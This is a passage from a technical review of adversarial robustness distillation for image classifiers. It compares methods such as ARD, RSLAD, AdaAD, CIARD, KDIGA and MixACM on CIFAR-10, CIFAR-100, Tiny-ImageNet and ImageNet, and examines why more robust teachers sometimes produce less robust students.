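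Zi and colleagues found the same effect with their variant of ARD under AutoAttack. A ResNet18 student was more robust than its teacher when the teacher was small, particularly when it was another ResNet18. They call this robust underfitting, meaning that one round of adversarial training leaves a network less robust than its architecture allows, and a second round with the first network as teacher recovers some of the difference. A plausible reason is that soft labels are easier to fit. A hard label requires full confidence at every point near an ambiguous image, and a small network may not be able to provide that without fitting other images less well.

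But part of the jump to 51.21% probably comes from a weak starting point. Zi and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet18 without a teacher and got 51.11% under 20-step PGD at the best point in training and 48.72% at the end. The tests seem equivalent, since both groups report 56.61% for a TRADES WideResNet with the same natural accuracy. A better-trained teacher would have left less room for the student to improve.

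### The label weight and the cost of training

With the TRADES WideResNet as teacher and MobileNetV2 as student, ARD students also lose robustness when the true labels enter the loss, but more slowly than clean-input students do.

| Label weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| 0.05 | 84.70% | 46.28% |
| 0.10 | 86.58% | 41.16% |
| 0.30 | 90.57% | 25.18% |
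| 0.50 | 83.00% | 13.09% |

Putting 5% of the loss on the true labels lowered the ARD student's robust accuracy by four points, whereas the same weight removed three-quarters of the student's robust accuracy in the clean-input experiment with a ResNet18 teacher. At a label weight of 50%, ARD's robust accuracy fell to 13.09%, far below that of adversarial training without a teacher. Natural accuracy had risen steadily with the label weight but also fell at 50%, so that run may have had another problem, but the decline in robust accuracy was already clear at 30%.

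The true labels harm robustness so much because ARD applies them to ordinary images, where no attack counteracts clues that help only on such images. Goldblum and colleagues tried adding a term that applies the labels to attacked images, and found that it harmed robustness. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) mixes the true label with the teacher's probabilities, and also finds that the true labels raise accuracy while the teacher's probabilities raise robustness. It recommends a roughly equal mixture as the better compromise, so the harm from the labels evidently depends on how a method combines them with the teacher's probabilities.

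The main drawback of ARD is its training time. Because it runs 10 attack steps per batch, it took as long as adversarial training, about 41 hours for MobileNetV2, compared with 5 hours for clean-input distillation.

Fast-ARD avoids most of this work. It uses each batch four or eight times in a row, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for both the weights and the image, so each pass updates both the weights and the attack. Goldblum and colleagues cut the number of epochs by the same factor to keep the total work constant. With four repetitions, training took 5.15 hours and produced a student with 83.51% natural and 37.07% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 13 points lower than with full ARD.

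Free adversarial training, which uses the same shortcut without a teacher, reached only 23.13% robust accuracy. The teacher therefore added about 14 points when the attacks used little compute and 3.5 when they were thorough. Goldblum and colleagues' claim that Fast-ARD beats their most robust clean-input MobileNetV2 in the same training time holds for the WideResNet teachers but not for the robust ResNet18, whose clean-input student reached 38.21%, with natural accuracy nearly seven points lower than Fast-ARD's.

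A developer can also use fewer attack steps. Going from six steps to four lowered the student's robust accuracy from 48.35% to 46.49% and raised its natural accuracy from 82.63% to 84.28%. Four steps need fewer than half of the gradient calculations and give about the same robust accuracy as a label weight of 0.05, so Goldblum and colleagues recommend using fewer steps rather than adding labels.

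### Changing the attack and the target

Later methods still alternate between attacking the student and correcting it, but they differ in what the attack tries to maximise and what the student must match on the attacked image. In the table, "answer" means the full set of probabilities. The objectives come from the comparisons by Zi and colleagues and by Lee and Chung, and those for methods with two teachers come from *CIARD* (2025).

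| Method | The attack maximises | The student must match, on the attacked image | Further terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | Student's loss against the true label | Teacher's answer on the ordinary image | Optional true label on the ordinary image |
| IAD | Student's loss against the true label | A mixture of the teacher's and the student's own answers on the ordinary image | None |
| RSLAD | Difference between the student's answer on the attacked image and the teacher's on the ordinary image | Teacher's answer on the ordinary image | Teacher's answer on the ordinary image, given the ordinary image |
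| AdaAD | Difference between the student's and teacher's answers on the attacked image | Teacher's answer on the attacked image | None in usual practice |
| MTARD | Student's loss against the true label | Robust teacher's answer on the attacked image | Ordinary teacher's answer on the ordinary image |
| CIARD | Difference between the student's and ordinary teacher's answers on the attacked image | Robust teacher's answer on the attacked image | Ordinary teacher's answer on the ordinary image, and a push away from its wrong answers on attacked images |

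Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021) observed in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* that attacks on the student become harder as it becomes more robust. The teacher then misclassifies more and more of the attacked images, which were not in its own training data. Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), therefore adjusts how much the student relies on the teacher. If the teacher classifies both the ordinary and the attacked image correctly, the student follows it. If the teacher is right only on the ordinary image, the student follows it in part and otherwise relies on its own answer. If the teacher is wrong on both, the student relies only on its own answer. The weight on the teacher is the probability it gives to the true class on the attacked image, raised to an adjustable power.

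In tests by Zi and colleagues, IAD was no better than ARD under AutoAttack, with 49.10% against 49.19% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The problem Zhu and colleagues identified is real, but ARD largely avoids it because it trains the student to match the teacher's output on the ordinary image. That probably explains why IAD's extra precaution gains so little. The test conditions may also have put IAD at a disadvantage, since Zi and colleagues gave it a larger teacher than its original design uses.

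Zi and colleagues' variant, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), removes the true labels from the whole procedure, including the attack. Suppose a robust teacher gives a photograph of a cat 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for truck, and an attacker can change the student's answer from the same probabilities to 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25. The student's loss against the true label is 0.36 for both answers, so ARD's attack, which maximizes that loss, gains nothing from the change. The student's divergence from the teacher rises from zero to 0.32, so RSLAD's attack, which maximizes that divergence, would favor the change.

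Zi and colleagues tested changes to the attack and the training loss separately on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 student. ARD, trained for as long as RSLAD, had 49.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing only its attack gave 50.35%, and replacing only its training loss gave 49.94%. Replacing both gave 51.49%, which was 2.3 points above TRADES without a teacher. The changes helped more together than separately, which may explain why Goldblum and colleagues had dismissed similar ideas. They found that an attack maximising the divergence from the teacher lowered natural accuracy without improving robustness, and that adding a distillation term on ordinary images sharply reduced robust accuracy. They seem to have tested each change separately, and at a temperature of 30, while RSLAD uses 1.

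Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD), from 2023, uses the teacher in the attack. *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge* (2024) describes the attack as a search for the point where student and teacher disagree most. The student then learns to match the teacher at that point. In the two-number example, the student's and teacher's scores differ by 10·x₂, so the difference is largest at x₂ = 0.2 or −0.2. Once that term is gone, the scores agree everywhere in the square and the loss is zero. ARD and RSLAD would still require the student's score to be flatter than the teacher's, which a small network may be unable to achieve.

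The attack and the target seem to depend on each other here, too. When Goldblum and colleagues kept their usual attack but used the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target, both natural and robust accuracy fell. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (2023) reports that AdaAD loses much of its robustness when its attack uses the student alone.

The attack takes considerable computation because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher, and the developer can no longer store the teacher's outputs in advance. Lee and Chung compute the teacher's gradient once per image and use a linear approximation to estimate its outputs at nearby points, which makes the attack almost four times faster with similar results.

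### Results under AutoAttack

The next table compares these methods by accuracy under AutoAttack. The student is a ResNet18, or a close variant of it for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The first column of results comes from Zi and colleagues, whose teacher was the TRADES WideResNet (53.08% under AutoAttack). The other columns come from Lee and Chung, who distilled 15 robust CIFAR-10 teachers with each method. The averages over those teachers are calculated from their individual results.

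| Training method | CIFAR-10, TRADES teacher | CIFAR-10, average of 15 teachers | CIFAR-10, best of the 15 teachers | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 45.83% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 10.91% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.23% | 46.46% | 46.46% | 13.33% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 45.2% | 50.82% | 19.90% |
| IAD | 49.10% | 45.2% | 50.55% | 20.56% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 47.6% | 52.21% | 21.42% |
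| AdaAD | Not tested | 49.1% | 53.24% | 22.11% |

RSLAD beat ARD with all 15 teachers, by 2.4 points on average, and AdaAD beat RSLAD with all 15, by another 1.5 points. IAD and ARD were practically equal. Replacing the attack in existing methods can also raise natural accuracy. *MMARD* (2025) gave ARD and IAD an attack that produces images closer to the teacher's decision boundary, and the resulting students reached 85.79% and 85.45% natural accuracy, slightly above the teacher's 84.92%.

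Distillation did not always beat training without a teacher. The ARD student was more robust than the TRADES network with only 4 of the 15 teachers, the RSLAD student with 11 and the AdaAD student with 12. The ARD student's robustness ranged from 40.64% to 50.82% depending on the teacher, a wider range than the difference between any two methods. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a theoretical study of why some robust teachers fail, still uses RSLAD as the standard way to train the student.

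The teacher-free baselines also vary between studies. The TRADES ResNet18 reaches 49.23% accuracy in one study and 46.46% in the other, on the same dataset and under the same attack, a difference larger than most of the gains between methods. Zi and colleagues trained their baselines with the original settings and reported the best checkpoint, while Lee and Chung used one schedule for all methods. A developer who wants to know what a teacher adds needs a baseline from the same study, preferably a well-tuned one.

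On Tiny-ImageNet, the teacher added much more, between 6.6 and 8.8 points over TRADES. One likely reason is that Lee and Chung's teacher had been trained on extra images from a generative model, and the student had not. The student may have learned some of what those images taught the teacher by training on the teacher's outputs.

Training a small network directly on generated images seems to work better still, at least on CIFAR-10. Two of Lee and Chung's 15 teachers are small. A ResNet18 trained with such images has 55.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a variant of similar size trained with 100 million of them has 58.50%. None of the students they distilled from the teachers reached 54%. A ResNet18 can therefore be more robust than current distillation makes it, so the student's size is not the only limit.

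### Two teachers

A robust teacher also passes on its errors on ordinary images. Most students in these experiments have natural accuracies of 83–85%, about ten points below a normally trained ResNet18. Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD) adds a second, normally trained teacher for the ordinary images and uses the robust teacher for the attacked ones.

*CIARD* identifies two weaknesses in this arrangement. The teachers give the student conflicting guidance, and the robust teacher gets worse on attacks against the student as training proceeds, as Zhu and colleagues had observed. CIARD therefore subtracts a term from the loss to push the student away from the ordinary teacher's answers on attacked images where those answers are wrong. After 50 of the 300 epochs, it also starts retraining the robust teacher on the images that the attack produces, at a very low learning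 rate. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD.

| Training method | ResNet18, natural / robust accuracy | MobileNetV2, natural / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 84.20% / 45.85% | 83.87% / 46.84% |
| RSLAD, one teacher | 83.99% / 53.94% | 83.20% / 53.25% |
| MTARD, two teachers | 87.36% / 50.83% | 89.26% / 44.16% |
| CIARD, two teachers | 88.87% / 51.70% | 89.51% / 47.67% |

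With a ResNet18 student, CIARD's natural accuracy was 4.9 points higher than RSLAD's and its robust accuracy was 2.2 points lower. With MobileNetV2, natural accuracy was 6.3 points higher and robust accuracy 5.6 points lower. *CIARD* ranks methods mainly by the average of the two accuracies, and the CIARD method beats RSLAD on that measure for both students. A developer who cares most about attacks would still choose RSLAD. MobileNetV2 trained with CIARD is less than one point more robust than the same network trained adversarially without a teacher, and the two teachers mostly improve accuracy on ordinary images.

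CIARD's two new components, retraining the teacher and the push loss, account for a small part of the result. In a separate test on ResNet18, the framework without them had 87.76% natural accuracy and 53.84% robust accuracy under a second version of PGD. Adding both raised these to 88.86% and 54.54%.

*CIARD* does not include AutoAttack in its main results. It includes one part of AutoAttack, a random search, but with 100 attempts per image, while Lee and Chung allowed 5,000. In tests by Zi and colleagues, the robust accuracy of ResNet18 students was about three points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, so CIARD's ResNet18 would probably fall below 50% under AutoAttack.

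## Can robustness be passed on by matching gradients, even to a different architecture?

Matching gradients can pass on only part of a teacher's robustness to a different architecture. Shao and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's input gradients as well as its outputs. When the teacher was a robust convolutional network (the older type of image network, which includes ResNet and MobileNetV2), a vision transformer became much more resistant to very small perturbations without being attacked during training. It had almost no resistance to perturbations about three times larger, which the teacher still often withstood.

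### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Clean-input distillation compares the two networks' outputs at each training image but ignores how those outputs change nearby. Shao and colleagues' method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), adds a term for this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KDIGA}} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big) + \mu\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x)) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x))\big\|_2$$

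The first two terms are the ordinary distillation loss. In the third, ∇ₓ is the input gradient, the double bars give the length of the difference between the two gradients, and μ sets how much this term counts. For each batch, the developer runs both networks on the ordinary images, computes each network's loss against the true label and propagates both losses back to the pixels. The developer then updates the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

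In the two-number example from the section on clean-input distillation, the student's score differs from the teacher's by 10·x₂. This difference is zero on all the training data, so the distillation term is zero. At the input (1, 0), the teacher's input gradient is (−0.27, 0), but the student's is (−0.27, −2.7). The third term, the distance between these gradients, is 2.7, and training can reduce it only by shrinking the factor of 10.

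An input gradient has one number for each pixel value, whatever network produced it. A developer can therefore compare the gradients of a teacher and a student directly, even when their architectures have entirely different internal layers.

### How far the guarantee holds

Shao and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that a student trained with KDIGA is at least as robust as its teacher if the student's loss is zero on all the data and both networks are linear throughout the region that the attacker can reach around each image. Two functions that are linear in a region and have the same value and slope at one point in it are equal throughout the region, so an attack that fails on one network also fails on the other.

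The zero-loss assumption undermines the proof. The input gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(y,\,p(x)) = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

where z_k is the score for class k, p_k is its probability, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. To conclude that the two networks' scores have the same slopes, the proof needs the factors p_k − y_k to be nonzero. But a total loss of zero includes a zero loss against the true label, which requires p_k = y_k for every class. The gradients then match whatever the slopes are. (No network with finite scores reaches a loss of exactly zero anyway.)

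Removing the label term from the loss repairs the proof for two classes but not for three. Suppose the teacher gives every image a score of 3 for cat, 0 for dog and 0 for truck, while the student's scores are 3, 20·x₂ and −20·x₂. Where x₂ is 0, the two networks have the same outputs. Their input gradients are also the same, because dog and truck have equal probabilities and their opposite slopes cancel. Both networks are linear, yet an attacker who raises x₂ to 0.2 gives the student a score of 4 for dog, which beats 3 for cat. The attack works because KDIGA compares only one combination of the class slopes, while an attacker can exploit the slope of any class.

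Proposition 2 needs neither assumption. It bounds how much the two networks' losses can differ on an attacked image:

$$\big|\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)) - \mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x+\delta))\big| \;\le\; \gamma_{\text{student}} + \gamma_{\text{teacher}} + \phi$$

Each γ measures how far a network's loss departs from linear within the attack budget. φ adds both networks' losses on the ordinary image to the budget times the size of the gradient difference. A student with a low loss, a small gradient difference and a nearly linear loss must therefore behave much like its teacher under attack.

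### Results on CIFAR-10

Shao and colleagues distilled the TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2 and measured some of these quantities on 1,000 test images. They combined KDIGA with ARD in two ways, one using gradients from ordinary images and the other using gradients from attacked images. They measured robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Departure from a straight line, 8/255 | Gradient difference |
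|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 84.92% | 82.36% | 56.68% | Not reported | – |
| Undistilled student | 91.82% | 7.43% | 0.00% | 21.7 | 4.10 |
| Ordinary distillation | 92.56% | 42.74% | 5.97% | 10.3 | 1.96 |
| KDIGA | 93.03% | 60.68% | 17.81% | 4.9 | 0.59 |
| ARD | 91.65% | 80.35% | 20.73% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| KDIGA and ARD, ordinary images | 92.22% | 83.29% | 25.85% | 2.4 | 0.34 |
| KDIGA and ARD, attacked images | 90.67% | 81.82% | 27.50% | 2.4 | 0.38 |

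KDIGA tripled the robust accuracy of ordinary distillation at a budget of 8/255 and had the highest natural accuracy of all. But its student's loss departs from linearity by 4.9, about twice the loss of a network that guesses at random among ten classes (2.3). The linearity assumption therefore fails at this budget, and the bound in Proposition 2 is too loose to guarantee anything. The quantities in the bound still roughly track robustness. KDIGA and ARD have almost the same gradient difference, but ARD's loss surface is straighter and its student is more robust. KDIGA matches the gradient at a single point, while ARD trains the student at some distance from that point.

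ARD is more robust than KDIGA by 20 points at 1/255 and by 19 points at 4/255. At 8/255 the two differ by about three points, so Shao and colleagues' description of their robustness as comparable holds there.

All these students had a label weight of 0.5, which penalises ARD heavily. Goldblum and colleagues trained students without labels, using what is probably the same pair of networks. Their ARD student had 50.42% robust accuracy, almost twice the best result in the table, and their student distilled on clean inputs had 21.69%, slightly more than KDIGA. However, the clean-input student had only 85.6% natural accuracy, compared with 93.03% for KDIGA. The main attraction of KDIGA on CIFAR-10 is therefore that it gives some robustness without reducing natural accuracy. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that ARD is more robust without labels, but they did not run KDIGA without them.

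### From a convolutional network to a vision transformer

A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across an image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses attention, a mechanism that lets every patch draw information from every other. To transfer robustness from the first design to the second, Shao and colleagues used as the teacher a ResNet50 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 (0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1). The student was ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, which they trained further with KDIGA at a very low learning rate. They trained the ResNet students from scratch.

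The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images under 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. The larger perturbation budget, 0.01, is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

| Network | Natural accuracy | PGD, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | PGD, 0.01 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 (teacher) | 63.1% | 59.4% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 30.0% |
| Ordinary ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
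| ViT-S/16, KDIGA from ResNet50 | 77.7% | 50.4% | 32.6% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 68.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18, KDIGA from ResNet50 | 54.2% | 37.5% | 31.9% | 9.2% | 3.9% |
| ResNet50, KDIGA from ResNet50 | 58.8% | 42.2% | Not tested | 12.4% | Not tested |

At the smaller budget, the transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 6.0% to 32.6%, about three-quarters of the teacher's, and its natural accuracy stayed where it was, more than 14 points above the teacher's. The paper's text compares the 32.6% with 0.4%, but that is the ordinary ResNet18's figure. At a budget of 0.005, the transformer's accuracy was 13.4% and the teacher's was 35.0%. At 0.01, well below the budget the teacher had trained against, the transformer's was 1.1% and the teacher's was 30.0%.

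PGD overstated the transformer's robustness. Under PGD, it was 13 points more robust than the ResNet18 student at 0.003, but under AutoAttack its lead was less than one point. At 0.01, the ResNet18 was ahead. A developer who tested a converted model only with PGD would have concluded that changing the architecture had helped.

However, the change of architecture does not seem to be the main reason for the losses. When the student was another ResNet50, it reached only 42.2% under PGD at 0.003 and 12.4% at 0.01, against 59.4% and 49.0% for its teacher. Most of the robustness at the larger budget was therefore lost even between identical designs. Larger students did slightly better, with robust accuracy at 0.01 rising from 9.2% for ResNet18 to 12.7% for ResNet101. Shao and colleagues did not distill the ResNet50 into the transformer without the gradient term, so it is unclear how much of the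 transformer's gain came from matching gradients and how much from the rest of the training.

Results in the other direction are harder to interpret. When an ordinary ViT-S/16 taught a ResNet18 with KDIGA, the student had 25.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.003 while its teacher had 6.0%, so the student can't have inherited the extra robustness. One likely explanation is that the transformer's input gradients are smaller or smoother than a ResNet18's, so matching them flattens the student's loss surface. If so, some of the gain from any KDIGA teacher may come from flattening that a developer could get without a teacher.

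Shao and colleagues' example of a student surpassing its teacher is a different transformer, DeiT-S/16. They report 0.4% accuracy for it under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, compared with 48.9% under PGD, and its natural accuracy differs between their two tables. The reported results for this model probably contain an error and should not be counted as evidence.

### Matching gradients through output differences

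*Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* tests whether the teacher's gradients contribute more than flattening. Its method, the Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM), is an extra loss term for ARD and similar methods. These already compute an attack δ on the student, and IGDM compares how much each network's scores change from one side of the image to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IGDM}} = D\big(z_{\text{student}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{student}}(x-\delta),\;\; z_{\text{teacher}}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{teacher}}(x-\delta)\big)$$

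Here z is the full list of class scores and D is a measure of difference, such as the KL divergence. If a network is close to linear near the image, each difference is about twice the network's slope in the direction of δ. In the two-number example with δ = (−0.2, −0.2), the teacher's score changes by −0.4 and the student's by −4.4. Because IGDM uses the scores of all the classes, it would detect the student above whose dog and truck slopes cancel.

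Linearity is a much safer assumption here because the students are trained on adversarial examples throughout. For three adversarially trained CIFAR-100 teachers, a linear estimate missed only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output under random noise of up to 8/255. The missed share stayed small while a student trained with ARD, but kept growing in ordinary training.

The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for a ResNet18 student. The teachers are WideResNets with 38.83% (CIFAR-100) and 56.94% (CIFAR-10).

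| Training method | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with IGDM | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 18.86% | 29.16% | 41.12% | 49.63% |
| ARD | 24.77% | 28.79% | 49.49% | 50.20% |
| RSLAD | 26.76% | 29.78% | 52.13% | 53.10% |
| AdaAD | 28.06% | 30.32% | 52.79% | 54.02% |

IGDM improved every method, adding two to four points to the distillation methods on CIFAR-100 and about one point on CIFAR-10. The first row is the most informative because the student learned from the true labels and matched only the teacher's gradients. On CIFAR-100 it became more robust than students trained on the teacher's probabilities with ARD, RSLAD or AdaAD. On CIFAR-10 it matched ARD but not RSLAD or AdaAD. The adversarially trained baseline was weak, though, which partly explains the size of the gain.

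To test the flattening explanation, the same paper replaced the teacher's score difference with zero, which trains the student to be flat in the direction of the attack. On CIFAR-100, this raised ARD's accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.77% to about 26%, compared with 28.79% for ARD with IGDM, while natural accuracy fell from 61.51% to 57.73% or lower. So flatness explains about a third of IGDM's gain in robustness, and matching the teacher's actual slopes explains the rest.

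The paper also compared the input gradients directly, as KDIGA does. It varied the weight of the gradient term from 1 to 10,000, but the best student reached only 25.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, hardly more than with ARD alone. The gradients did not match at low weights, and at very high weights the student stopped learning the task and its natural accuracy fell to 43.22%. The paper attributes this to the input gradient being too close to raw pixels to be a good training target.

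That seems to conflict with the results of Shao and colleagues, who gained five to seven points by adding KDIGA to ARD. However, their ARD student started at 20.73% because of the label weight, which left more room for improvement. The accuracies they report for the CIFAR-10 students are also all under PGD. Direct gradient matching may therefore help mainly when the rest of the training is weak.

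IGDM also saves time. AdaAD normally needs the teacher in every attack step. With IGDM and an attack on the student alone, an epoch took about a third as long, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was still higher (29.34% against 28.06%). But all the teachers and students in these experiments are convolutional networks, and IGDM has to attack the student, as ARD does.

### Matching internal features

A developer can also train the student to match the teacher's internal representations. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) use this approach to pass robustness to a successor model, because developers change their models frequently and have to repeat adversarial training each time. The student trains on ordinary images with their true labels, and an extra loss term penalizes the distance between the outputs of its last internal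 layer and the teacher's.

The idea builds on work by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the class well but can be reversed by a small change. They used a robust network to make new training images with fewer such patterns. According to Vaishnavi and colleagues, a ResNet50 trained normally on these images had 21.8% accuracy against a weak attack but only 2.3% at the budget that the robust network had trained against. Passing robustness on through the training data failed in much the same way as KDIGA did.

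Matching the internal layer worked better. On a reduced version of ImageNet, Vaishnavi and colleagues used a robust AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012, to teach the 50-layer ResNet50. This was about 18 times faster than adversarially training the ResNet50, but accuracy was about 6% lower on ordinary images and about 12% lower on attacked ones. So an old, shallow robust model can pass much of its robustness to a newer, deeper one, at least when both are convolutional.

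*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches the student to the teacher at several layers. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels, and each channel records where in the image one learned pattern appears. *MixACM* takes the highest value in each channel as a measure of how strongly the network detected that pattern. It scales the vector of these values to a standard length and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's vector at the end of every block of layers. The training inputs are blends of two ordinary images, and the student also learns from the teacher's soft labels and from blended true labels.

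On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet student trained this way, without any attacks during training, had 90.76% natural accuracy and 53.93% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES gave the same architecture 84.92% and 53.08%. Most of the student's robustness came from the channel lists. It reached 48.38% under PGD with the lists alone and 0.21% with soft labels alone. Matching all the blocks gave 56.65%, and matching only the first layer gave 0.31%.

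The next table shows that the student's size matters a great deal. In each network's name, the first number is the number of layers and the second is how many times wider those layers are than in a basic network. The teacher is WideResNet-28-10, and robust accuracy is accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Student | Size relative to teacher | Adversarial training, no teacher | Channel matching |
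|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-20 | 506% | 49.11% | 58.36% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100% | 49.23% | 54.05% |
| WideResNet-16-10 | 47% | 47.55% | 48.09% |
| WideResNet-16-5 | 12% | 48.11% | 36.95% |
| WideResNet-10-1 | 0.21% | 38.85% | 1.15% |

The method is much better than adversarial training when the student is at least as large as the teacher, about equal when the student is half the teacher's size, and fails when the student is tiny. Under AutoAttack, the half-size student was slightly behind adversarial training (43.64% against 44.51%). A small network can reach 38.85% with adversarial training, so limited capacity does not fully explain the tiny student's failure.

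On ImageNet, Awais and colleagues distilled one ResNet50 into another, and the student reached 33.63% accuracy under PGD at 4/255. Shao and colleagues' ResNet50 student reached 12.4% at a smaller budget, 0.01. The two studies used different teachers and training schedules (120 epochs against 50), but the gap is wide enough to suggest that matching internal features transfers more robustness than matching input gradients when the teacher and student have the same architecture. Matching features block by block requires some correspondence between the teacher's layers and the student's, but a convolutional network and a transformer have no obvious one. Awais and colleagues tested only ResNets and WideResNets.

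Lee and Chung write that methods that match gradients or features on ordinary images inherently sacrifice robustness because they are designed to avoid the computation that attacks require. The results above mostly support this, except for the large students in *MixACM*.

### Other changes of architecture

Recent research on adversarial distillation has rarely crossed between families of image networks. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trains one large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones, so a developer can extract a robust student for any device without retraining. The students vary in depth and width but belong to the same family as the large network, either ResNet or MobileNet. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) matches internal features to improve certified accuracy, and its teachers and students share an architecture.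 *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second altered image, on which the teacher does at least as well as on the original, but it too passes robustness on through the teacher's predictions.

*Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) reports that several teachers with different architectures produce a more robust student than teachers that share one. The method relies on teachers that are not easily fooled by each other's adversarial examples, so when an attack fools one, another can probably still guide the student.

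The clearest recent case of transfer between architecture families comes from vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) points out that most earlier distillation methods are hard to apply to these models because those methods need an adversarially trained teacher. *MMT-ARD* (2025) uses one robust and one ordinary teacher, apparently both large vision transformers. It reports gains of 2.52 points in robust accuracy and 3.64 points in natural accuracy for a convolutional ResNet-101 student. This supports transfer from a transformer to a convolutional network, though the gain is small.

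State-space models are a third family. They read an image as a sequence of patches and carry information forward in a fixed-size state, which avoids comparing every patch with every other. VMamba is the best-known one for images. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found it more robust to adversarial examples than transformers, and according to the survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024), this advantage shrinks as the models grow. The survey also reports that the weak points are the parameters that feed each patch into the state and read the result out, and it lists adversarial training designed for VMamba as future work. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published experiment that distills adversarial robustness into or out of a state-space image model.

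## Why does a more robust teacher sometimes produce a less robust student?

The best current explanation is that a very robust teacher can give confident answers on training images that a small student has no robust way to classify, so the student memorises those images and becomes easier to attack. Lee and Chung saw a more robust teacher produce a less robust student when they distilled 15 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers into a ResNet18 with RSLAD. Their most robust teacher has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its student has 44.07%. A teacher with 56.94% gave a student with 52.21%. The same ResNet18 reached 46.46% with TRADES and no teacher, which is higher than it reached with the most robust teacher.

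### Is the teacher too large?

Zi and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in 2021. According to Lee and Chung, Zi's team found that a student's robustness rises with the teacher's size until the teacher is moderately larger than the student, then declines. Zi's team called this robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small network cannot represent what a much larger one computes.

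Results from Dong, Koniusz and colleagues in *Adversarially Robust Distillation by Reducing the Student-Teacher Variance Gap* also show saturation. They separately distilled a WideResNet with 61.03% accuracy under AutoAttack and a ResNet18 with 48.90% into new ResNet18 networks. With RSLAD, the students reached 51.36% and 50.78% respectively, so a teacher that was 12 points more robust improved the student by only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-100 with ARD, the weaker teacher's student did about as well as the stronger one's (26.13% against 26.02%). A vision transformer with 49.66% produced a ResNet18 student with 49.74%, so a teacher from another family of networks was not much worse. But none of these teachers harmed their students in the way Lee and Chung observed.

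If a capacity gap were the whole explanation, teachers of the same size should produce similar students. The table groups some of Lee and Chung's teachers by architecture and lists teacher and student accuracies in the same order.

| Teacher's architecture | Parameters | Teachers' accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53%, 61.55%, 63.38%, 67.73% | 49.56%, 42.28%, 41.08%, 49.07% |
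| WideResNet-34-20 | 185 million | 57.71% | 50.58% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20%, 65.87%, 70.69% | 50.94%, 48.89%, 47.38% |

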